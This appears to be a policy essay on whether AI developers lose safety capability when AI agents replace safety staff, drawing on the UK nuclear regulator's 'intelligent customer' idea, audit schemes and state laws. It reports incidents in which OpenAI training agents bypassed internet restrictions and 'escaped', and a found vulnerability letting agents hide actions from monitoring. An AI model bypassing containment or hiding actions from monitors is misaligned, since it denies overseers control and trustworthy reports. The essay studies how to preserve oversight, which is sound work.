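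People doing safety work also have trouble keeping up with the systems they are meant to control. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and considers this crucial if safeguards are to scale with the models' abilities. If AI agents take ten times as many actions next year and the number of people monitoring them stays the same, each person will have to cover ten times as many actions.

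On the **judgement view**, safety capability is an organisation's ability to judge safety work for itself, so any loss of competent judgement reduces it, even if output rises. A developer relies on safety results when it decides to release a model, and it has no good reason to rely on a result if none of its staff can tell whether it is sound. This view is close to ONR's idea of core safety capability, and ONR lists a shortage of staff able to make an informed judgement among the risks of outsourcing.

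A loss of expertise is also harder to notice than a loss of output. Anyone can count the evaluations and see that a developer is running fewer, but if it loses the people who understand them, the reports keep coming and may even look better than before. The developer can restore output within days by starting more agents, but replacing an expert may take years.

Taken literally, the judgement view is too strict. Every resignation would reduce safety capability, and no amount of useful work could make up for it. The view also counts knowledge that nobody uses. Some NASA engineers understood the danger to Columbia, but their knowledge did not change the decision.

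On the conditional view, a gain in output can offset a loss of staff only if the remaining staff can judge the results they rely on, evidence independent of the agents shows that the extra work is sound, and the developer can cope if it loses the agents. ONR treats outsourcing in a similar way.

A company under commercial pressure could abuse the conditional view by choosing conditions it already meets, so the conditions have to be specific and written down before the change begins. The conditional view also depends partly on the judgement view, since it takes competent people to decide whether the conditions hold.

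### Where the views part

Under all three views, a change is acceptable if it increases output and leaves in-house judgement intact, and unacceptable if it reduces both. The views differ when output goes up but judgement goes down, as usually happens when agents replace staff. The disagreement then depends largely on how the agents' mistakes are distributed.

Suppose agents run 400 evaluations, 20 for each of 20 dangers, and 20 of the 400 (5%) are unsound. If the mistakes are spread evenly, each danger has one unsound evaluation and 19 sound ones. The developer would probably reach the right conclusion about every danger even if nobody found the unsound evaluations, and the change would be a gain, as the output view implies.

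The 20 bad evaluations could instead all concern the same danger. For example, the agents might write every test for deception in a way that lets the model recognise it as a test. The error rate would still be 5%, but the developer would have no reliable evidence about deception, because the 380 sound evaluations cover other dangers. It needs someone who can look at a clean set of results and recognise a flaw that affects all of them.

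AI systems are prone to shared blind spots, so it seems more realistic to assume that their mistakes cluster than that they occur independently. But a developer can't assume that twelve human colleagues would have caught such a mistake either.

The developer could get better evidence from a trial in which the old team and the smaller team with agents separately evaluate the same models for two quarters. An outside group would plant flaws in both teams' material, some of familiar kinds and some of kinds neither team had seen. The developer would compare how many real problems each team found in the models, how many planted flaws each caught, and whether the staff could explain the results they had accepted.

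If the smaller team found more real problems and caught at least as many of the unfamiliar flaws, that would strongly support the output view. If it caught more familiar flaws but fewer unfamiliar ones, the judgement view would be right that something important had been lost. No developer is known to have published such a comparison. A year without incidents would not show which view is right, because serious failures may be rare under either arrangement.

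Until better evidence exists, the conditional view is the most useful for making decisions. The output view leaves out the judgement needed to tell good work from bad. The judgement view doesn't distinguish between a team that understands everything it tests and one that tests for everything it should. A developer needs both abilities, and under the conditional view it can benefit from automation without assuming that the benefit is real.

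### A test in five questions

The conditions can be put as five questions, which a developer should answer in this order:

1. Does the new work add to what staff do, or replace it?
2. Can someone inside the company still perform each of the five functions of an intelligent customer?
3. Are the checks on the work independent of whoever or whatever does it?
4. Can the work continue if the supplier or the model is withdrawn?
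5. Can the developer reverse the change, and how quickly?

**Adding or replacing.** If agents run extra tests and staff go on doing what they did before, the developer has lost nothing so far. But work meant as an addition can still replace existing work. If the same twelve people have to read 400 reports instead of 40, they will give each one less attention. The developer should compare how staff spent their time before and after the change, and ask them what they have stopped doing. ONR recommends consulting the people affected because many of them have unique knowledge of how they do their work. For example, someone who reads the reports may also be the only person who notices when the test software starts to behave oddly, although no job description mentions this.

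For each of the five functions, the developer should name a person and have that person demonstrate it. That person must also have enough time and authority to perform it at the new volume of work. Someone who supervises training runs must also know when to act, as OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026 illustrates. An agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions, and a human reviewer acknowledged the resulting alert. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and there was confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

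If nobody can perform one of the functions for work the developer relies on, the substitution has reduced safety capability, even if output has grown. This question comes before the remaining three because a developer needs competent staff to answer them reliably.

A model is a weak check on another copy of itself, and the team that built the AI agents is a weak judge of how well they work. If the checks are not independent, the developer may still use the agents' work, but it should not count the extra output as making up for the staff it has lost.

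In an independent pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes, so the evidence for the fixes still came from OpenAI itself.

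### When the model is withdrawn

A contractor can go bankrupt or end a contract, and an AI system can become unavailable because its developer no longer considers it safe to run. This happened after the incident of 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This was its second training pause in about two months, and Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face break-in had proved insufficient.

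OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

It is less clear whether safety work was exempt. The statement that Business Standard quotes includes evaluation in the pause and mentions no exemption for safety work. It also makes further red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the company's own defences) a condition for ending the pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company used its strongest models for this red-teaming, and according to the press accounts, the agents' tests took place before the restart.

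It is therefore reasonable to infer that at least one kind of automated safety work continued, the tests of whether agents could escape. OpenAI may not have regarded these tests as an exception, since it needed them in order to lift the pause. We cannot infer the same about automated grading or alignment research, which may have stopped completely.

The August pause had a different scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying it would keep its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to validate its safeguards. A developer therefore can't assume that a future pause will exempt its evaluations just because an earlier one did.

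A developer whose agents produce 400 evaluations a quarter would lose about 48 of them in eleven days without those agents. A developer is most likely to withdraw its models after a serious incident, when it most urgently needs to know what they can do. It would then have more safety work to do without its main means of doing it.

OpenAI now relies more on models for one of its safeguards than it did then. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), teams of its strongest models now test its containment continuously. In another pause, OpenAI would have to let some of the models it distrusted keep testing, use weaker models, or have people do the testing.

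A developer should decide in advance which safety work has to continue if it pauses its use of AI agents, who would authorise that work and under what restrictions. It also needs to know how long the remaining work can wait. An exploratory study may be able to wait a month, but a test to confirm whether a released model is dangerous may not. If the developer cannot do urgent work without the agents, it should count the substitution as a reduction in safety capability for that work. It can test whether it can do the work without them by switching them off for a week at a quiet time.

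### How fast the change can be reversed

ONR wants licensees to make organisational changes reversible where they can. If the consequences could be serious, a licensee may need to keep the ability to go back for some time after the change. Replacing safety staff with AI agents is harder to reverse than it may look, because a developer can switch off the agents in a minute but needs much longer to get the people back.

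Larger cuts to a team take longer to reverse because fewer experts remain to train newcomers. Suppose a team has shrunk from twelve to three and each person can train one newcomer at a time. If hiring and training a specialist takes nine months, as in the earlier example of a small team, the team will have six members after nine months and twelve after eighteen. The developer might release several models in that time. If only one expert had remained, reaching at least twelve would take four rounds of training, or three years.

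The answer would be different if the other nine had moved to other jobs in the company and still read a few evaluations every month, because they could return within days. The developer would have to renew this arrangement as people left, and check occasionally that the managers of those who remained would release them.

The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum describes several ways to keep a change reversible while a licensee carries it out. In shadow working, the company tries out the new arrangement before fully switching to it. Hold points stop the change until someone has confirmed that the previous stage went well. An AI developer could have agents and staff do the same evaluations for two quarters, then reduce the team in stages and pause for a check after each one. ONR recommends early-warning indicators such as overtime, unfinished training and maintenance backlogs. For an evaluation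 team, the equivalent of a maintenance backlog would be the number of results that managers want to use but nobody has read.

If the change begins late, the developer should recheck its assessment. ONR asks this of licensees because other things may have changed in the meantime. At an AI developer, the agents may have changed, so a plan approved in March for one model may not suit the version available in July.

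### From twelve staff to three

A hypothetical developer has twelve people who read 40 evaluations a quarter, with two of them reading each one in full, for a total of 80 readings. The developer then keeps three people and uses AI agents to run 400 evaluations a quarter, grade the results and write the reports.

| | Before | After, with the same reading time per person | After, with four times the reading time per person |
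|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluations produced | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Readings by staff | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Evaluations read in full by two people | 40 (100%) | 10 (2.5%) | 40 (10%) |
| Evaluations that nobody reads in full | 0 | 390 | 360 |

In the last column, people read as much in total as they did before the change. This is possible only if reading used to take no more than a quarter of their time. If it took exactly a quarter, the three now spend all their time reading, and nobody has time to decide which dangers to test for, write specifications or supervise the agents.

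Under ONR's method, the change belongs in Category 1 because it is a large cut to a safety function. The developer may not lower the category by citing the agents' good results or its plans for checking them.

On the output view, the change is a gain at either reading rate, provided the evaluations are of similar quality. The developer tests ten times as much, and some of the 360 extra evaluations may reveal dangers that the old team would never have looked for. On the judgement view, the change is a reduction at either rate. Even when the three people read 40 evaluations, the company has lost nine people who could have challenged a result, and one resignation would leave it with only two readers.

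Judged by the conditional view's five questions, the developer has reduced its safety capability while increasing its output. The agents replace staff work as well as adding to it. At the lower reading rate, nobody at the company can properly review most of the results it relies on, so the change fails the second question and counts as a reduction. At the higher rate, the three can review 40 results but have no time for the other functions, so the change fails that question too. The agents also grade their own evaluations, nobody could maintain the work during a pause, and rebuilding the team would take about eighteen months.

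Some safeguards would alter this verdict, and others would not:

| Safeguard | Effect | Does it alter the conditional verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second grader from the same family of models | Catches some random slips but shares the first grader's blind spots | No |
| Double the number of agents | Produces 800 evaluations, of which people read at most 5% | No |
| Base release decisions only on evaluations that two people have read, and treat the rest as leads to follow up | The developer stops relying on results that nobody has judged | Partly: the three still lack time for the other functions |
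| Keep six staff, each with twice the old reading time | Two people read each of 40 evaluations, and half of everyone's time is left for other functions | Partly: the work still depends on the agents |
| Keep the other six in the company and in practice | They can return during a pause or if the change goes wrong | Yes, together with the two previous safeguards and an independent check |

With six staff, the same number of readings as before, and a rule about which results count, the change is much closer to an addition than a replacement. The developer still relies on about 40 evaluations that people understand, and uses the other 360 to decide where to look next. If one of those 360 suggests a new danger, two people read it before the developer acts on a reassuring result. The developer should respond to an alarming result without waiting for this reading, because briefly delaying a release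 does less harm than ignoring a real danger.

It also matters which evaluations the staff read. If the 400 evaluations cover 20 dangers, the staff can read two for each danger. If every evaluation for one danger had the same fault, they would then read two that had it, though they would still have to recognise it. If they read only ten evaluations in full, they would read none for at least half of the dangers. An outside group should plant flaws to test whether the readers and the graders catch them, because the arrangement otherwise has no independent check.

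On the judgement view, there would still be a loss while only six people did the work full-time, though a much smaller one. Supporters of the output view might object that the developer is paying six people to stay in practice when it could use them elsewhere. This objection is reasonable if they would do more valuable safety work there. The developer should then assess both moves as one change, and could accept a small loss in evaluation for a larger gain in, say, alignment training. If the six would instead build products, or be let go to save on salaries, no safety gain would offset the loss.

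The developer could also have reached the same three-person team without ever proposing it. If nine people had left over two years and agents had taken over each person's work, every departure would have looked like a Category 3 change. The verdict should be the same, because the company would still have three people, 400 evaluations and eighteen months of rebuilding ahead of it. But by then it would have lost the chance to run the old and new arrangements side by side, and the people who could have told it what the agents were missing.

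## Showing outsiders that the capability exists

To outsiders, a team of three that cannot review its 400 evaluations may look much like a team of twelve that understands all 40 of its own, because both can produce signed reports. An auditor, a regulator or the developer's own board therefore has to read the reports and also question the people who signed them.

ONR gives its inspectors a list of things a licensee should be able to explain about selected pieces of contracted work. An outsider could use most of the list, with few changes, to question an AI developer.

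### Five questions and the documents behind them

The outsider would choose several pieces of work that the developer accepted in the past year, some from outside evaluators and some from AI systems, and interview the person who accepted each one. This adaptation of ONR's list is an inference:

| Question | Document to check | If an AI system did the work |
|---|---|---|
| How did you decide that you needed outside expertise? | A note of the need, dated before the contract | Who decided that an AI system could do this task, and on what evidence? |
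| How did you arrive at the specification? | Early drafts, compared with the supplier's proposal | Who wrote the instructions, and which shortcuts did they rule out? |
| Why did you choose this supplier or model? | The technical assessment of the other bids | How did this version do when staff tested it on similar work? |
| How did you judge the result? | The reviewer's notes and questions to the supplier | Which outputs did a person read, and how many planted flaws does that person usually find? |
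| Why does this result help to show that the model is safe? | The safety argument and the slides that executives saw | What would be left of the argument without the AI system's results? |

The supplier should not be in the room when an outsider questions the developer's employees. If an employee says that the evaluator would be the best person to answer, that is some evidence, on all five questions, that the developer lacks in-house expertise.

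Some documents are useful evidence because few people would think to prepare them for an auditor. ONR's inspectors look for evidence that the licensee took effective action when a contractor's work fell short, so an auditor could ask to see a report that the developer sent back to a contractor. ONR also wants a formal handover when an intelligent customer role changes hands during a project. If the person who specified an evaluation left before the results arrived, the auditor should ask what their successor was told.

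The outsider has to choose the sample. Suppose a developer accepted 40 pieces of work in a year, and for ten of them the person who signed cannot explain the result. A random sample of eight has about a 92% chance of including at least one of those ten, but the chance could be zero if the developer picks the eight.

A board can ask the same questions and, unlike an auditor, needs nobody's permission to see confidential results. ONR expects board members to have suitable training for their role as the ultimate intelligent customer. A director who has never heard a good answer to these questions might accept a poor one if it is given confidently.

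### A strong answer and a weak one

The two answers below are invented. An auditor asks how an employee judged an outside evaluation in which a model failed in all 200 runs to break into a simulated company network.

A strong answer might be: "I picked 30 transcripts myself. In four of them the attack tool had crashed, and the evaluator had counted those runs as failures by the model. We checked all 200 together and found 22 runs like that. The evaluator fixed the tool and reran them, and the model broke in twice. I accepted the report as evidence that the model rarely succeeds under these conditions, but not as evidence that it can't, so we kept the extra safeguards on."

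A weak answer might be: "The evaluator is one of the most respected in the field, and several other developers use it. The report was thorough. It went through our normal review process, the head of safety signed it on 3 March, and nobody raised any concerns."

The weak answer describes the supplier's reputation and the developer's procedure but not the result, so all of it could be true even if the tool had crashed in every run. The strong answer gives the auditor facts to check. The developer's logs should show which transcripts the employee opened, and the evaluator can confirm that it repeated 22 runs.

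The auditor shouldn't fail anyone on one answer, because some competent people assume that auditors want to hear about procedure, and others are nervous. A good follow-up is to ask what would have made the employee reject the report. Someone who understood the evaluation can usually give two or three reasons straight away.

### What the EU code asks

A useful test case for the current rules is a developer that has excellent outside reports and nobody able to judge them.

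The rules that come closest to catching it are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having model evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk, and to giving them enough access, time, computing power and support. They also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own evaluations, with some exceptions, such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

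The developer in the test case would probably fail the code's requirement if it had no qualified evaluation team. A developer whose team runs its own tests well but never examines the outside reports might still meet it, because the requirement concerns the people who conduct evaluations. Accepting someone else's evaluation is a different task, and the team may have no time for it.

### What the American state laws ask

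California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on publication. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), both laws and a newer one in Illinois require developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports, and report risk assessments and serious incidents to state officials. These duties alone would not expose the developer in the test case, which could accurately describe its use of outside evaluators and publish a summary of their favourable findings without having to show that anyone on its staff understood them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, so no outsider has to check whether staff understand the findings.

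The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as SB 315, does require an audit. Frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

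The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Its provisions on frameworks and audits set no matching requirement for the developer's own staff. The closest provision requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how the developer designates and empowers the senior people responsible for those controls. A developer could still give the power to delay a release to a senior person who cannot tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

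So the Illinois audit might catch the developer in the test case if the auditor interprets "internal controls" to include competent review, because the auditor would then ask the questions in the table above. An auditor who thinks of a control as a documented step would only confirm that the step was completed and signed.

A developer could remove the doubt on its own by promising in its published framework to have each outside evaluation accepted by a named employee who can explain it. The developer has to comply with its framework, and the audit covers that compliance, so the auditor would have to check whether the developer kept the promise. Few companies are likely to volunteer for this, but a board could insist on it.

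The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to have rigorous expert review when it had no experts might break this rule. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and executives who don't know enough to recognise poor review may sincerely believe theirs is good. Employees may be a better source of information, since the people who assess risks would be among the first to know if nobody read the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous reporting process for staff and summarise the disclosures for officers and directors every quarter.

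California has passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise on staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The law doesn't require developers to hire such an organisation, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer may still want an audit, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider the fact that one was done.

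The other law, AB 1405, concerns the registration of AI auditors and was also enacted on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A pre-enactment version, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would have required the same agency to set up online enrolment and charge auditors a fee.

Neither law would directly identify the problem with the developer in the test case, since both are about the quality of the auditor. Auditor quality still matters, because an auditor without its own experts could not tell the strong answer above from a fluent but made-up one. Outsiders would then be relying on an unqualified auditor to vouch for a developer that also lacks expertise.

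### AI Assurance Levels

An audit can last three weeks or several years, and readers of the report need to know how much the auditor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. A higher level means the auditor has seen more and taken less on trust.

| Level | Length and access | Contact with staff | Estimated cost |
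|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with a little internal information | Interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents such as unredacted safety cases, and some continuous monitoring | Interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams about how they make decisions in practice | $1 million or more |
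| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Interviews with anyone relevant, review of major decisions as they happen, and an assessment of safety culture | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; methods meant to detect deliberate deception by the company | Interviews and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

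Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year, but thought the two higher levels needed research first. Several of them work for organisations that do assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the practical difficulties but also belong to a field that would grow if developers bought more audits.

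None of the four level descriptions includes a test of whether staff can judge the work they accept. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them and learns who reports to whom, so the developer in the test case would probably pass.

An AAL-2 audit might expose a lack of in-house expertise, because the auditor compares policy with practice and can detect what Brundage and colleagues call "negligence and sloppiness in safety practices". But in one of their example conclusions for this level, the auditor has reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. A developer could meet both conditions with a sound evaluation that it had bought and didn't understand. The public would have good reason to trust that evaluation, because a competent auditor had repeated it, but no reason to expect the developer to notice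 if the next one were faulty.

An AAL-3 auditor who sat in on release decisions for years would almost certainly notice if nobody at the developer could answer technical questions. Embedded evaluators are similarly well placed to notice, even during a shorter stay, because they work alongside the staff. The check should not be done by whoever supplied the work, though, so METR would be poorly placed to audit how well Anthropic judges METR's reports.

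A check of staff competence would fit easily into the scheme. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors to learn who is responsible for what and how the company produces its documents, because this helps auditors judge how far to trust everything else. An AAL-2 auditor who is already interviewing safety staff could ask them the five questions about eight pieces of accepted work, probably in a few days.

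The result would need an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, for example when the company changes the model or its safeguards. For a finding about competence, the assumptions would include that the same people are still in their jobs and that their review workload has not tripled. A published statement might read: "We chose eight of 40 accepted evaluations at random. In seven cases the person who accepted the work could explain its limits without help. This finding lapses if either of the two reviewers leaves." Outsiders would learn much more from this than from a statement that the developer has a robust review process, and it would reveal no trade secrets.

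### Does the check reward paperwork?

A developer that expects these questions can write a policy, fill in acceptance forms, coach its staff and pass, while the people who find faults lose a month of work to the preparations. The Nimrod safety case is a good reason to take this objection seriously, because its large amount of paperwork made an unsafe aircraft look safe. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and that it is easy to audit what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk.

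ONR's guidance partly shares this weakness. ONR expects a licensee to have an intelligent customer policy, formally appointed post holders and an auditable trail of evidence, all of which a company can produce without understanding the work. But ONR also tells inspectors to have the licensee demonstrate its capability on selected activities. The value of an inspection depends on how much weight the inspector gives these demonstrations.

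An AI developer can demonstrate its expertise better by having staff review a flawed report than by offering them for interview. The auditor brings a report the staff have never seen, on a test similar to ones they buy, and knows that the report has a serious flaw. The staff get the underlying transcripts and an afternoon to decide whether they would accept the report. They can't prepare a document for this, and coaching helps only if it makes them better at finding flaws, which is what the auditor wants. Interviews are less reliable because people can learn to talk like specialists without being able to do what specialists do.

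One exercise is weak evidence of a reviewer's skill, because chance affects the result. The auditor should use several reports, including at least one sound one, so that a reviewer who rejects everything doesn't get full marks.

Auditors still need some paperwork. Without a record of why the developer accepted an evaluation in March, an auditor who arrives in November has to rely on people's memories. A reasonable rule is that auditors ask only for records that staff would need for their own work, such as the reviewer's notes and the signed decision. The developer could probably stop producing documents that exist only for auditors.

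### Judging competence without settled standards

The other serious objection is that AI safety has little to measure competence against. Nuclear engineering has established codes, decades of operating experience and recognised qualifications, so an inspector can check whether an engineer chose the right code and applied it correctly. In AI safety, two capable researchers may disagree about whether a test for deception measures anything, and an auditor who sided with one of them might fail a developer for a reasonable opinion.

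Brundage and colleagues concede that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. BSA, a software industry group, opposed SB 813 on related grounds. It said that a state scheme for verification organisations was premature while AI assurance methods were still evolving, and that the bill did too little to ensure the organisations would be competent. The two complaints are related, because a state that can't yet define competence risks giving official status to organisations that lack it.

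The objection is right about some judgements. An auditor can't certify that a developer has correctly estimated the chance that its model is deceptive, because nobody knows the right answer. A professional qualification in alignment research would also be hard to defend today, and it might exclude people with good but unfashionable ideas.

Much of the check, however, concerns facts that don't depend on settled standards, such as whether the evaluator tested the version that the developer released, whether 22 runs crashed, or whether ten favourable results all came from the same grading model. A reviewer who doesn't know these things about a report they accepted has failed by any standard. The exercise with a planted flaw also has a known answer, as long as the auditor picks flaws that any competent researcher would recognise once shown them.

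Where experts disagree, the auditor can look at how the employee reasons. Someone who relies on a deception test should be able to give the best argument against it and explain why they relied on it anyway. The auditor doesn't have to agree. To keep the assessment from depending on their own opinion, the auditor could write down before the interview what a sufficient answer would contain. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same precaution for evaluations, so that auditors do not adjust their criteria once they know the results.

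The lack of standards also makes in-house judgement more important. A nuclear licensee with a mediocre engineer can rely on a code that better engineers wrote. A developer that buys a deception test has no such code, so it must either decide for itself what counts as good enough or rely entirely on the evaluator's opinion. Making that decision is one of the five functions of an intelligent customer.

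For now, auditors can therefore detect a lack of competence more reliably than they can confirm competence. An auditor can say with some confidence that a developer's staff did not understand what they accepted. If the staff do well, the auditor can report that they knew the facts, found the planted flaws and gave reasons for their choices, but the staff may still share a mistake with everyone else in the field, including the auditor.
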